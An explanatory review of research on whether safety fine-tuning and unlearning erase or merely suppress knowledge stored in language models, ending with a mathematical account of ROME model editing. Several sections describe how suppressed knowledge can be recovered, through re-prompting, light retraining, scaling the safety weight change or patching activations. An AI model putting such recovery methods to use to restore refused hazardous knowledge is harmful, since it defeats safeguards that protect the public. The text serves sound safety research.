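# Can localised model editing change the knowledge a language model stores after safety fine-tuning?

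## What would it mean to change a stored fact?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by repeatedly giving every possible next fragment a probability and picking one. The information it can produce without being given a document comes from billions of numbers set during training, and is called its *parametric knowledge*. Some of that knowledge is dangerous, so developers add *safety fine-tuning*, further training that teaches the model to refuse or avoid harmful outputs. Separate research has produced *localised edits*, which are calculated changes to a small, chosen set of the numbers, meant to alter one or more facts. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit are the best-known methods. For example, a successful edit might change the model's answer about which country Paris is in from France to Italy.

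Whether we can conclude that the editor found the stored fact and replaced it depends on what it means for a model's weights to store a fact.

### Inside the model

A model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. Its *weights* are numbers learned in training, and they stay fixed while the model answers. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes for each input. These don't last beyond the answer, so a fact the model keeps between conversations has to be in the weights.

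Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, follow a single token through the machine. Each token position has a *residual stream*, a running vector that begins as a context-free description of the token. The stream passes through a stack of blocks, and each block contains an attention layer and an MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron). Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions, so that "bank" near "water" and "mud" becomes a riverbank. MLP layers work on each position separately: they combine what is already in the stream and add associated information from their own weights. Neither kind of layer overwrites the stream. Each adds its output to it:

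new x = old x + attention output + MLP output

After the last block the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

### How training sets the weights

Most facts enter a language model during *pretraining*, when the model predicts the next token over a very large body of text and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a recent open model, describes two more rounds of text prediction after this, followed by supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. These later stages are called *instruction tuning* because they turn a program that continues documents into one that follows instructions.

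Safety fine-tuning mostly works the same way, with different examples. In the supervised version, developers pair harmful requests with refusals and train the model to reproduce the refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the language model towards answers with a higher predicted reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains, and trains directly on pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. For each harmful prompt, *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) sampled several answers from the model and kept a pair if they included both a natural refusal, marked as chosen, and an unsafe completion, marked as rejected.

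All three procedures score the text a model produces. A model that no longer stores a bomb recipe can get the same score as one that stores it but refuses to give it, so the training objective does not reward removing the recipe over refusing.

*Unlearning* objectives are more ambitious, since developers intend them to remove specified knowledge from the model. Some lower the probability of the unwanted text by running training in reverse on it. Others scramble the activations that the topic produces. These methods may not actually remove the knowledge.

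### From "Paris" to "France"

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked out how two older open models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete prompts such as "Paris is in the country of". For each model, they took about 1,200 prompts that it already completed correctly, blocked one part of the computation at a time, and checked how this impaired the model's answers.

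First, early MLP layers add information related to the city to the stream at the position of "Paris", most of it irrelevant to the question. When the researchers switched off a run of early MLP layers in GPT-2, the share of subject-related words they could read from the subject's vector fell by about 88%. Switching off attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. Next, information from the words that express the relation, "is in the country of", moves to the last position. Higher attention layers then extract the requested attribute from the "Paris" vector and add it to the stream at the last position, where the model predicts "France". Attention layers performed this extraction in 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, and MLP layers in 31.3%.

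The same experiments suggest that a fact can be stored in more than one place. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2, and 39.3% in GPT-J, the researchers found an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) whose weights linked the subject to the attribute. Their method for reading those weights is approximate, but the results suggest that "Paris is in France" can be stored in both the early MLP layers and attention. The balance also differs between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that factual recall was concentrated more in attention than in MLP layers in models based on Qwen, a widely used open family.

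MLP layers still get most of the interest from editors, because of a picture that Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, set out. An MLP layer, in its simplest form, has two weight matrices. Call the rows of the first one keys, k₁ to kₙ, and the rows of the second one values, v₁ to vₙ. The layer compares the incoming vector x with every key, which gives one coefficient per key, and then adds up the values in those proportions:

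mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

In the model they studied, the function f sets negative numbers to zero. Each key therefore detects a pattern in the text, and its value makes certain next tokens more likely. In their illustration, one key responds to text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and the matching value puts most of its weight on "while". The ideal case for an editor would be one key that responds to "Paris" and whose value makes "France" more likely.

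Real layers are messier. The model in that study had 16 layers with 4,096 key-value pairs each. Annotators looked at 160 keys and found a recognisable pattern behind every one, which supports the lookup-table description. The values fit it less well. Even in the upper layers, a value's top token matched the word that followed its key's strongest example only 3.5% of the time, though this was far above chance. A typical input activated hundreds of pairs per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction was not the top prediction of any single pair. "Lookup table" is therefore a fair description of the arithmetic, but it is misleading if it suggests that each fact has its own row.

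Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, offer a definition that does without the one-row assumption. A layer stores a set of facts if, for each subject vector, its output lines up better with the correct answer's vector than with any other answer's vector. The simplest memory they consider is a single matrix, the sum of one term per fact:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

Each term covers the whole grid of numbers, so all the facts share the same weights and interfere with each other a little. The researchers also point out that schemes with one neuron per fact use parameters less efficiently than trained models do. If that is right, the weights that store "Paris is in France" also store many other facts, and there is no separate entry to delete.

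### Four claims about a change

Suppose a developer modifies the model and it stops answering "France". Four things might be true, each requiring more evidence than the last.

1. **The output changed.** On the prompts that someone tried, "France" no longer appears.
2. **Internal access to the fact changed.** Some step on the route from "Paris" to "France" no longer runs as it did: a key stays silent, or attention fails to extract the answer.
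3. **The weights that carry the fact changed.** The association between Paris and France, as the weights hold it, is different from before.
4. **Nobody can recover the fact from the weights any more**, whether by prompting, by inspecting the activations or by training the model further.

The *storage claim* is that an intervention changed or removed the stored fact itself, not only its expression. This requires a change in the weights that carry the fact. Claiming that the fact was removed also requires that every method of recovering it fails.

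Most published safety figures measure outputs. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often successive versions of Olmo 3 gave unsafe answers to SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The rate fell from 39.0% in the base model to 3.9% in the finished instruction-following version. This is a large change in behaviour, but it doesn't establish whether any of the other three claims is true.

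Safety training is not the only reason a model may fail to recall a fact it stores. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it when given the original passage up to the missing words, and as known only if the model could answer differently phrased questions about it in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without intermediate reasoning. For example, a model may complete a sentence saying where Oasis played their first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at that club. Nobody had tried to suppress these facts, so even in an unmodified model, a wrong answer is weak evidence that the fact is not stored.

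A change in a model's parameters does not show that a stored fact has changed. Fine-tuning and editing both work by changing parameters, and even fine-tuning on cake recipes would change them. Keys are weights, just as values are, so an intervention that only blocks access to a fact also changes the parameters. A stored fact has changed only if the changed weights carry that fact and the change affects what they carry.

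### Suppression, erasure and the model that never learned

A model with no trace of a fact about Paris would still guess when asked about it, and would sometimes guess right. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) therefore defines unlearning by comparison with such a model, not by a score of zero. Let D be the training data and F the part that the model should forget. An unlearning method succeeds to the extent that the models it produces are statistically indistinguishable from models trained from scratch on D without F. A lower score can mean a worse match, because a blanket refusal can push the score on forbidden questions below that of the retrained model.

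The same device gives workable definitions for a single fact. *Suppression* means that the fact remains recoverable from the weights but the model no longer expresses it in the usual circumstances. *Erasure* means that the weights are no more useful for recovering the fact than those of a *reference model*, a comparable model that never learned it. Yoon and colleagues define forgetting by documents rather than facts. If F is an encyclopedia article on Paris, the retrained model will still learn the city's location from many other pages, and they accept that outcome. Erasing the fact itself is harder, because the reference model must not have learned it from any source.

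This leaves it unclear whether the reference model should know facts related to the erased one. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) shows that a model can often reconstruct an unlearned fact by reasoning from related ones. For example, a model that still holds "the Louvre is in Paris" and "the Louvre is in France" can infer that Paris is in France. Such a reconstruction counts against erasure only if the reference model lacks the facts about the Louvre, since otherwise the reference could make the same inference. Researchers should therefore state which related facts they assume the reference model knows.

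*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) instead treats a capability as erased when no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, even if light fine-tuning can restore some of it. That standard may suit a company whose customers can only prompt the model. It is too lenient for a claim about storage, because if light training restores a fact more easily than it would teach that fact to the reference model, the weights still held something that helped restore it.

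Two hard cases show why the definitions turn on recovery and not on which part of the model moved.

In the first case, the value vectors are intact but the keys no longer select them. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) came close to observing this in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They used DPO and another fine-tuning method to make two 7-billion-parameter models unlearn well-known concepts, then restored parts of the original models and measured how far the original predictions returned, with 1 as full recovery. Restoring the value vectors scored below 0.001, while restoring the coefficients in only the last two or three layers scored 0.8 or more. They conclude that unlearning changed how the models retrieve the knowledge, not the knowledge stored in the values.

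The value-vector result is weaker evidence than it looks, because restored values contribute little while the coefficients still give them almost no weight. The coefficient result is stronger evidence, because the treated model's own values came close to reproducing the original predictions when combined with coefficients from a run of the original model. But the original model had already done much of the computation needed to find the answer, so part of the recovered knowledge may have come from those coefficients.

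A value vector that pushes towards "France" is used for Lyon and Marseille too, so finding it unchanged does not show that the model still links France to *Paris*. The stored fact is the link between the two. If a small change restores that link, the intervention only suppressed the fact. The fact is gone if restoring the link is as hard as teaching it to the reference model from scratch, even if no value vector has changed.

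In the other hard case, the old fact stays beside a new one. Suppose that all the key and value vectors in the single-matrix memory have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. One editor adds the term (v_Italy − v_France)k_Parisᵀ to the matrix, and another adds 2v_Italy k_Parisᵀ. Given "Paris", both edited layers now point most strongly to Italy, so by the definition of Garcia and colleagues both store "Paris is in Italy". But the first edit cancels the French term, while the second leaves it at full strength beside an Italian term twice as large. If something later weakens the Italian term enough, the second layer will point most strongly to France again. Both editors changed weights that carried the fact, and testing only the layer's top answer cannot distinguish the two edits. Even the first edit cancels the French term in only one layer, and attention may hold the association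 as well.

### Two questions in one

Asking whether localised editing can change what a safety-trained model stores therefore combines two questions. The first is whether an edit works on such a model, meaning that the new answer appears, holds up under rephrasing, and leaves other facts and the refusals undamaged. Output tests can largely settle this. The second is whether a successful edit changed what the model stores. Passing an output test may not show this, since both editors of the toy matrix pass the same one. Conversely, an edit might completely rewrite the association in a model whose refusal training keeps both the old and new answers from appearing, and anyone who looked only at the output would record a failed edit.

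## Does safety fine-tuning change stored knowledge or only its use?

Safety fine-tuning always changes a model's weights. The question is whether the changed weights stored the facts that the model no longer outputs, or only controlled when it output them. Refusal training and unlearning need separate answers, because only unlearning aims to remove knowledge.

### A weight change that mostly affects unsafe requests

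Nobody has a complete list of what a real language model knows or which requests it should refuse. For *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) therefore built an artificial language in which they controlled both. They began by observing that a request combines a task with something to apply it to, and that neither part is unsafe alone. For example, "design a bomb" is unsafe, but designing a bicycle and giving the history of bombs are both fine.

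In the artificial version, a random grammar generates strings of symbols, and each task is a fixed rule that replaces every symbol with another. A request names two tasks and gives a string, and the correct answer is the string after both tasks are applied. The researchers marked some combinations of task and string as unsafe. They trained a small transformer, with about 3 million parameters in six blocks, to carry out all the requests. Then they trained copies of it to answer unsafe requests with a single meaningless symbol that stands for a refusal. Some copies learned this through supervised fine-tuning, some through DPO, and some through an unlearning objective that rewards the refusal symbol and penalises the forbidden answer. All of them learned to refuse with at least 99.6% accuracy.

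The researchers then subtracted the old weights from the new ones:

ΔW = W_after − W_before

Their main analysis covers the first matrix of the MLP layers in the last two blocks. In the lookup-table picture, this matrix holds the keys. For an input x, the safety-trained matrix computes

W_after x = W_before x + ΔW x

so ΔW x is everything that safety training added at this step. On safe requests it was close to zero. On unsafe requests it was much larger, and it pointed in directions nearly at right angles to any output the old matrix could produce.

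The shape of the matrix partly explains this result. The matrix turns 192 numbers into 768, so its outputs fill at most 192 of the 768 available dimensions, and even a random direction would lie mostly outside them. The shape doesn't explain the whole effect, because the weight change was further from a right angle in a copy that the researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions in the usual way.

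Safety training can block access to what a layer stores even when the change it adds, ΔW x, is at right angles to the old output, W_before x. Such a change cannot cancel the old output, but the layer next applies the function f, which (in its simplest form) sets negative numbers to zero. Suppose that two keys both score 2 on an unsafe request, so that W_before x = (2, 2), and that safety training adds ΔW x = (3, −3). The two vectors are at right angles because 2 × 3 + 2 × (−3) = 0. Their sum is (5, −1), which f turns into (5, 0). The second key now contributes nothing, although its value vector is unchanged.

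Jain and colleagues also tested what ΔW does by adding different amounts of it to the old weights:

W(α) = W_before + αΔW

The factor α scales ΔW, the weight change from safety fine-tuning, so 0 gives the original model and 1 gives the safety-trained one. As α rose from 0 to 1.5, the activations for safe and unsafe requests moved further apart. In models trained with supervised fine-tuning, raising α above 1 made refusals more robust with little loss on safe requests. Models trained with DPO or unlearning did not improve this way. These results support the view that ΔW mainly controls how the model treats unsafe requests.

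Safety fine-tuning changes a model's weights by ΔW, and multiplying that change by a factor α of 0 restores the original model. This works even if the training erased knowledge, because calculating ΔW requires a copy of the original weights. Recovering withheld knowledge by scaling down ΔW therefore doesn't show that the knowledge is still in the safety-trained weights.

They also scored how accurately each copy produced the forbidden answers to unsafe requests, which is more direct evidence about storage. Accuracy was 51.6–72.8% after supervised fine-tuning, 11.8–40.7% after DPO and 5.0–31.2% after unlearning. The lower figure in each range came from training with larger update steps. A model that refuses almost every time cannot also answer half the time, so this score presumably comes from giving the model the correct earlier symbols and checking the next one. If so, supervised refusal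 training often left the forbidden rule working, while unlearning with larger steps mostly did not. The low score after unlearning could still reflect suppression, since a rule can be intact but harder to trigger.

The safety data for the artificial language also rewarded the model for keeping the rules. Six of the ten tasks were safe with some strings and unsafe with others, so a model that lost the rules for those six would have failed on safe requests. The same is true of chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses, but a model can lose a specific recipe for a nerve agent without getting worse at anything the safety data rewards.

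The researchers checked their results on Llama, Meta's family of open models, using 500 safe and 500 unsafe prompts. The safety-trained versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B also separated safe from unsafe prompts internally, and in Llama-2 the weight change, ΔW, was again largely at right angles to the old weights. But Meta had not released an instruction-tuned Llama-2 without safety training, so the researchers had to calculate ΔW by subtracting the pretrained model's weights from the chat model's. It therefore includes the effects of both instruction tuning and safety training.

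### Toxic vectors that DPO leaves behind

Research on toxic language provides similar evidence. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examined how DPO makes a model less toxic. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarises the finding that DPO taught the model distributed offsets that bypass the vectors promoting toxic text, without removing those vectors.

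For example, suppose a toxic key is (1, 0) and the residual stream arrives as (2, 1). Their dot product is 2, so the layer adds the key's toxic value vector to the stream. Suppose training then changes the earlier layers so that together they add an extra offset of (−3, 0). The stream now arrives as (−1, 1), the dot product is −1, and f sets the coefficient to zero. The toxic vector no longer has any effect, even though training changed neither the key nor the value.

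This differs from the change Jain and colleagues measured in the keys themselves, but both can lower the coefficients that determine how much each value contributes. Toxicity is also more a manner of speaking than a piece of knowledge, and a vector that promotes insults doesn't link a subject to an attribute. That the vector remains after DPO shows that DPO can change behaviour without removing the weights behind it, but doesn't show what happens to stored facts.

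### Where facts matter before and after post-training

Du and colleagues did study facts. They compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had only pretraining, with two versions that also had *post-training*, meaning all training after pretraining. One was Meta's finished Instruct model, and the other was a version whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. They ran the same comparison on Mistral-7B, another open model.

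Their method is a form of causal tracing, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which ones restore an answer. They took pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". The model saw four labelled examples, then one of the statements, then the words "This statement is:", and had to continue with TRUE or FALSE. The researchers saved the residual stream at every layer and token position while the model processed the true statement. Then they ran the false statement and replaced a single vector with the saved one from the same place. For layer l and position i, the patching score is

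M(l, i) = log [ P(TRUE) / P(FALSE) ]

measured after the replacement. If replacing Seattle's vector with Paris's vector at some layer makes the model answer TRUE, that vector carries information the model uses to judge the statement. Repeating this at every layer and position, and averaging over many pairs, produces a map of where the relevant information is.

The maps were very similar before and after post-training. Copying a vector mattered at the subject, the object and the last token. Across seven sets of statements, with between 25 and 487 pairs each, the correlation between the base and Instruct maps ranged from 0.9805 to 0.9978. For the version with only supervised fine-tuning, it was at least 0.979. Mistral gave similar results, except on one set, where the supervised version called false statements true so often that its map was uninformative. One of the seven sets came from the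 supervised fine-tuning data, so it is less likely that the maps match only because post-training did not cover those topics.

The researchers then copied vectors between the models. When they copied a vector from the base model into a post-trained model (forward patching), the post-trained model almost always used it and changed its answer. Copying from a post-trained model into the base model (backward patching) often failed. They conclude that the base model's representations of facts still work after post-training, and that post-training also develops new ones that the base model cannot always use.

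Forward patching shows that the later layers of the post-trained model can still use the base model's format. It can't show whether the earlier layers still produce that format, because the copied vector came from the base model. Evidence about the earlier layers has to come from the maps, which the researchers made separately within each model, but these are coarser than the correlations suggest.

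Before comparing two maps, the researchers divided the scores in each map into 20 equal bands, set the lower ten to zero and gave the upper ten the values 0.1 to 1. This removes every weak effect and hides any difference in overall strength, because each map has its own scale. If every patching score in the Instruct model had moved halfway towards a common value, its map would look the same. Copying matters at only a few places, so most of the grid is zero in both models, which raises the correlation. Even so, in one set of statements the two maps differed by as much as 0.5 at a single point.

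The maps also track activations, not weights. A vector can matter at layer 10 because of weights in layer 3, and causal tracing has other limits as a guide to which weights store a fact. The maps don't show which fact the model stores, either. If post-training had taught the model that Paris is in Italy, the model would probably still process the city and the country at the same positions, and the map might hardly change.

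The experiment's largest limitation is its choice of facts. The statements concern cities, Spanish vocabulary, which of two numbers is larger, and general knowledge, none of which safety training tries to remove. The experiment is good evidence that post-training preserves the general mechanism for recalling facts, but it does not show whether hazardous facts, which safety training does target, are preserved equally well.

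Du and colleagues also found that post-training substantially changed a model's internal signal for refusal but barely changed its signal for truth. For each model, they subtracted the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones to get a "truthfulness direction". They calculated a "refusal direction" in the same way from harmful and harmless prompts. On the Instruct model's activations, a classifier built from the base model's truthfulness direction came within 4 percentage points of the accuracy of one built from the Instruct model's own, on every dataset. Adding the Instruct model's own refusal direction to its activations made it refuse all 100 harmless prompts tested, while adding the base model's made it refuse 8%.

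### Ordinary fine-tuning can hide facts too

Safety training may hide facts without erasing them, as other forms of fine-tuning can. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice medical questions and tested it on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The share of answers that exactly matched an accepted answer fell from 65.03% to 43.95%. This drop alone does not show that the model had forgotten the trivia.

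The researchers then asked about the same facts in different ways. When the model could choose from a list of answers, its accuracy hardly changed. The first token of the correct answer also stayed near the top of the model's ranking. They examined 300 questions that only the original model had answered correctly. In 77.3% of them, the problem was the format or length of the fine-tuned model's answer. When the prompt included four worked examples, the fine-tuned model answered 90.0% of the 300 correctly.

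This is good evidence that most of those facts were still in the weights, since worked examples can show a model how to answer but don't supply the answers to hundreds of unrelated trivia questions. The result is weaker evidence for anything like a hidden memory, because many of the failures were wordy answers that a strict scoring rule rejected, although some named the wrong thing. The 10% that the prompt did not recover may include facts that fine-tuning erased or that need a better prompt.

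Calderon and colleagues distinguish between encoding a fact and recalling it. When the models they tested could reason before answering, the models recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, so failures to recall encoded facts are often reversible. However, the study tested finished models and did not compare them before and after fine-tuning, so it can't show how many of these failures fine-tuning caused.

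Training can also increase the number of facts a model recalls. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward three open models for short, correct answers given without reasoning. They removed every test question that concerned the same fact as a training question, so the models could not learn the tested answers during this training. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, still rose from 30.15% to 46.39%.

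To find out where the extra answers came from, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from the models as they were before this training. They then looked at the questions where a model's most probable answer had been wrong. Reinforcement learning fixed about 84% of these failures when the correct answer appeared in at least 65 of the 128 samples, about 52% when it appeared in 9 to 16, and 6–13% when it never appeared. With 256 attempts per question, the original models could usually produce the facts that training had brought out. Some of those hits will have been lucky guesses, since 256 attempts are enough to name every country in the world. But guessing doesn't easily explain why the trained models got so many more questions right on a single attempt.

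Rewarding correct answers made models state facts that this training had not taught them, by making those answers more probable. Safety training that rewards refusals could make a model stop stating facts it still stores, by making those answers less probable. A different prompt or a little training may be enough to produce an answer that never appears in 128 samples.

The evidence favours expecting refusal training to suppress hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. The training objective doesn't reward removal, the weight change in the artificial-language experiment acts mainly on unsafe requests, and the mechanism for recalling ordinary facts looks much the same after training. This is an inference from related cases, because none of these experiments tested a real model's knowledge of a hazardous fact after refusal training against that of a reference model that had never learned the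 fact. It would be surprising if refusal training reliably erased hazardous facts, but it may weaken some as a side effect, just as some of the trivia errors in the study by Chen and colleagues were real errors.

### Putting an unlearned model back together

None of this settles what unlearning does, because unlearning trains the model directly against the unwanted text. The most detailed evidence comes from experiments in which Hong and colleagues made models unlearn well-known concepts and then restored parts of the original models.

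They worked with Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B and chose ten concepts for each, including Harry Potter, Star Wars and the Olympic Games. For each concept, they collected 6,000 passages from OLMo's pretraining data and from an open replica of Llama's. They trained the models to unlearn these passages with DPO and, separately, with Gradient Difference, which runs training in reverse on the unwanted text while keeping the model's behaviour on other text close to the original.

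To measure how much a restoration brought back, they defined a *Knowledge Recovery Score*:

KRS = 1 − (error after restoration ÷ error before restoration)

The error is the average squared difference between a model's scores for possible next tokens and the original model's scores, over 30 generated tokens for each of ten questions about the concept. If the unlearned model has an error of 10 and restoring some part reduces the error to 2, the KRS is 0.8.

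The researchers restored five neighbouring layers at a time. In one set of experiments, the restored part could affect the rest of the model. In a stricter set, they held the other parts at their unlearned values, so restored attention outputs, for example, could not change the MLP coefficients in later layers.

| What they restored | KRS, rest of the model free to respond | KRS, other parts held fixed |
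|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | below 0.001 | very small |
| Attention outputs | above 0.3 | about 0.08 (Llama), 0.2 (OLMo) |
| MLP coefficients in the last layers | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs together | above 0.9 at the peak | no result reported |

These results fit the researchers' conclusion that unlearning changed only retrieval, but they would also fit others.

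The rows of the table aren't directly comparable, because value vectors are weights, while coefficients and attention outputs are activations that the original model computed for the question being asked. Hong and colleagues did not run the matching test for coefficients, which would be to restore the key weights and let the unlearned model compute its own coefficients from them.

A change in coefficients also implies a change in weights. A coefficient is f(x · k), where x is the incoming vector and k is the key, so it can change for the same prompt only if x or k changes. Either way, weights that help link the subject to the answer have changed. If we call the value vectors "knowledge" and everything else "retrieval", we are assuming that unlearning spared the knowledge.

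The late coefficients also carry part of the original model's answer. If the question is who Harry Potter's best friend is, they select value vectors that make "Ron" more likely. A model never trained on text about Harry Potter might also produce "Ron" after receiving these coefficients, if it had value vectors that promote common English names.

A control experiment could measure how serious this is. Researchers could teach an invented fact to one copy of a model, then move that copy's late coefficients into an untaught copy. If the untaught copy then scored close to 0.8, a high KRS would be very weak evidence about what the receiving model stores. A score near zero would make the original conclusion much stronger.

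The score above 0.9 has the same weakness, but more severely. Once the researchers have replaced both the attention outputs and the coefficients in a group of layers, the value vectors are almost the only part of those layers that still comes from the unlearned model. A near-complete recovery therefore shows that unlearning barely changed the value vectors, but it doesn't show that the unlearned model could produce the answer from the question without these replacements.

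The attention results are more helpful because they show that at least some of the unlearned model's keys still worked. Restoring the original model's attention outputs raised the KRS above 0.3 when later layers could respond, but only to about 0.08 in Llama and 0.2 in OLMo when the coefficients could not change. The difference must come from coefficients that the unlearned model computed with its own keys after receiving better input, so unlearning had acted partly by changing the information that reached those keys. Because the restored outputs came from the original model, this too is only partial evidence that the unlearned weights hold the link.

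Another complication is that the KRS compares scores for every token in the vocabulary instead of counting correct answers. If unlearning changed a model's tone or format along with its facts, restoring the old tone would raise the KRS even if the model still named the wrong friend.

Hong and colleagues also tested four unlearning methods on unrelated questions. As training went on, answers about the target concept drifted from the original ones, and so did answers to the unrelated questions. They take this as a sign that unlearning changes a retrieval mechanism that the whole model shares. But damage to weights that many facts share would cause similar drift.

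For unlearning, the evidence supports a narrower conclusion than for refusal training. Two fine-tuning methods, applied to two 7-billion-parameter models, left the value vectors largely intact and changed the output mainly through the coefficients of the last layers. A claim of erasure therefore cannot rest only on the model's answers. However, this result does not establish that the complete link from subject to answer survived, and it may not hold for rare facts, which appear in only a handful of documents, or for methods that confine unlearning to chosen components. Jain and colleagues found low scores after unlearning in their artificial language, so real loss remains possible. A retraining test would be better evidence than restored activations. It fine-tunes the unlearned model on some of the lost facts and checks whether others return, which gives the model no information about the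 facts being checked.

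## How does a localised edit rewrite a fact?

When Hong and colleagues made models unlearn topics such as Harry Potter, the fine-tuning left the value vectors almost unchanged and altered the coefficients that select them. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) instead leaves a layer's coefficients alone and changes its value vectors, so that the coefficients for "Paris" now produce an output that leads to "Italy". Someone using ROME chooses a layer, finds one vector that represents the subject and another that produces the new answer, and calculates the new weights with a formula, without training the model on new text.

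### Choosing a layer with causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. Du and colleagues' version of causal tracing copied activations between a true statement and a false one. The version behind ROME instead damages the subject with random noise. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle".

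1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses much of the information about the subject, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved vector, at one layer and one token position. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

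The score for the restored vector is

indirect effect = P(Seattle, restored run) − P(Seattle, corrupted run)

A large effect means that this one vector carries enough information to bring "Seattle" back, even though the subject's tokens are still scrambled.

Meng and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, an older open model with 1.5 billion parameters, already completed correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject, around layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring a vector at the very end of the prompt in the last layers also had a strong effect, which is unsurprising because that vector is already close to the answer. The new finding was the effect in the middle layers at the end of the subject's name.

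A vector in the residual stream contains the output of both attention and MLP layers, so the researchers tested these separately. Restoring the output of one attention or MLP layer usually had a negligible effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They then restored single residual stream vectors again while holding the MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers mostly kept theirs. This pattern did not appear when they held the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead. This suggests that restoring the early vectors helps because MLP layers further up turn them into information the model can use.

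Meng and colleagues hypothesised from these averages that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the subject's last token. They also conjectured that any of these layers could store any fact equally well. They edited layer 18 of GPT-2 XL by default and tried other layers for comparison.

The evidence for a region is much stronger than the evidence for layer 18. The MLP result appeared only when intervening on ten layers at once, and it averages over exceptions. For example, when the model recalled where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the important token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric". Tracing also changes activations, not weights, and Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that tracing results for a fact do not predict which layer is best to edit.

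### The ROME calculation

ROME edits only the matrix that holds a layer's value vectors. Call it W, and write the value vectors v₁ to vₙ as its columns. The layer's output is then the same sum as before:

Wk = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

Here k is the list of coefficients (m₁, m₂, …, mₙ) that the layer computes for its current input. The editing literature calls this whole list the *key* and the layer's whole output the *value*. A key in ROME is therefore an activation, not a row of weights as in the earlier lookup-table picture, and the edit leaves the weights that produce it unchanged.

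To find the key k\*, the editor runs the model on text that ends with the subject, such as "Paris", and reads the coefficients at the subject's last token in the chosen layer. These depend a little on the preceding words, so the editor averages them over several short random openings. Without these openings, ROME's overall score on GPT-2 XL fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

**Finding the value v\*.** The editor now looks for an output that would make the model say "Italy". They freeze all the weights, replace the layer's output at "Paris" with a trial vector z, and adjust z by gradient descent to reduce

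L(z) = −log P(Italy | "Paris is in the country of", z) + drift penalty

averaged over the random openings. The first term gets smaller as "Italy" becomes more probable. The drift penalty compares the model's predictions for "Paris is a" with and without z, and grows as they move apart, which helps keep Paris a city. The best z found within 20 steps becomes v\*.

**Inserting the pair.** The new matrix W′ must return v\* for k\*, and should disturb everything else as little as possible. Let K be a matrix whose columns are the keys the layer already handles, and let V hold the matching values. ROME solves

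minimise ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k\* = v\*

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The derivation assumes that pretraining had already made W the best solution without the constraint, which means that WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. (The symbol ᵀ turns a matrix's columns into rows.) Write C for KKᵀ. The constraint adds one term to this condition, with an unknown vector Λ:

W′C = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Subtracting the old condition leaves (W′ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ. Multiplying by C⁻¹, the inverse of C, gives the edit:

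W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

To find Λ, put this into the constraint W′k\* = v\* and solve:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The numerator is the gap between the desired output and the layer's current output. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that the output for k\* changes by exactly that gap. The change to W is one column multiplied by one row, which is a rank-one matrix, hence the method's name. It adds a multiple of the same vector, Λ, to every value vector in the layer.

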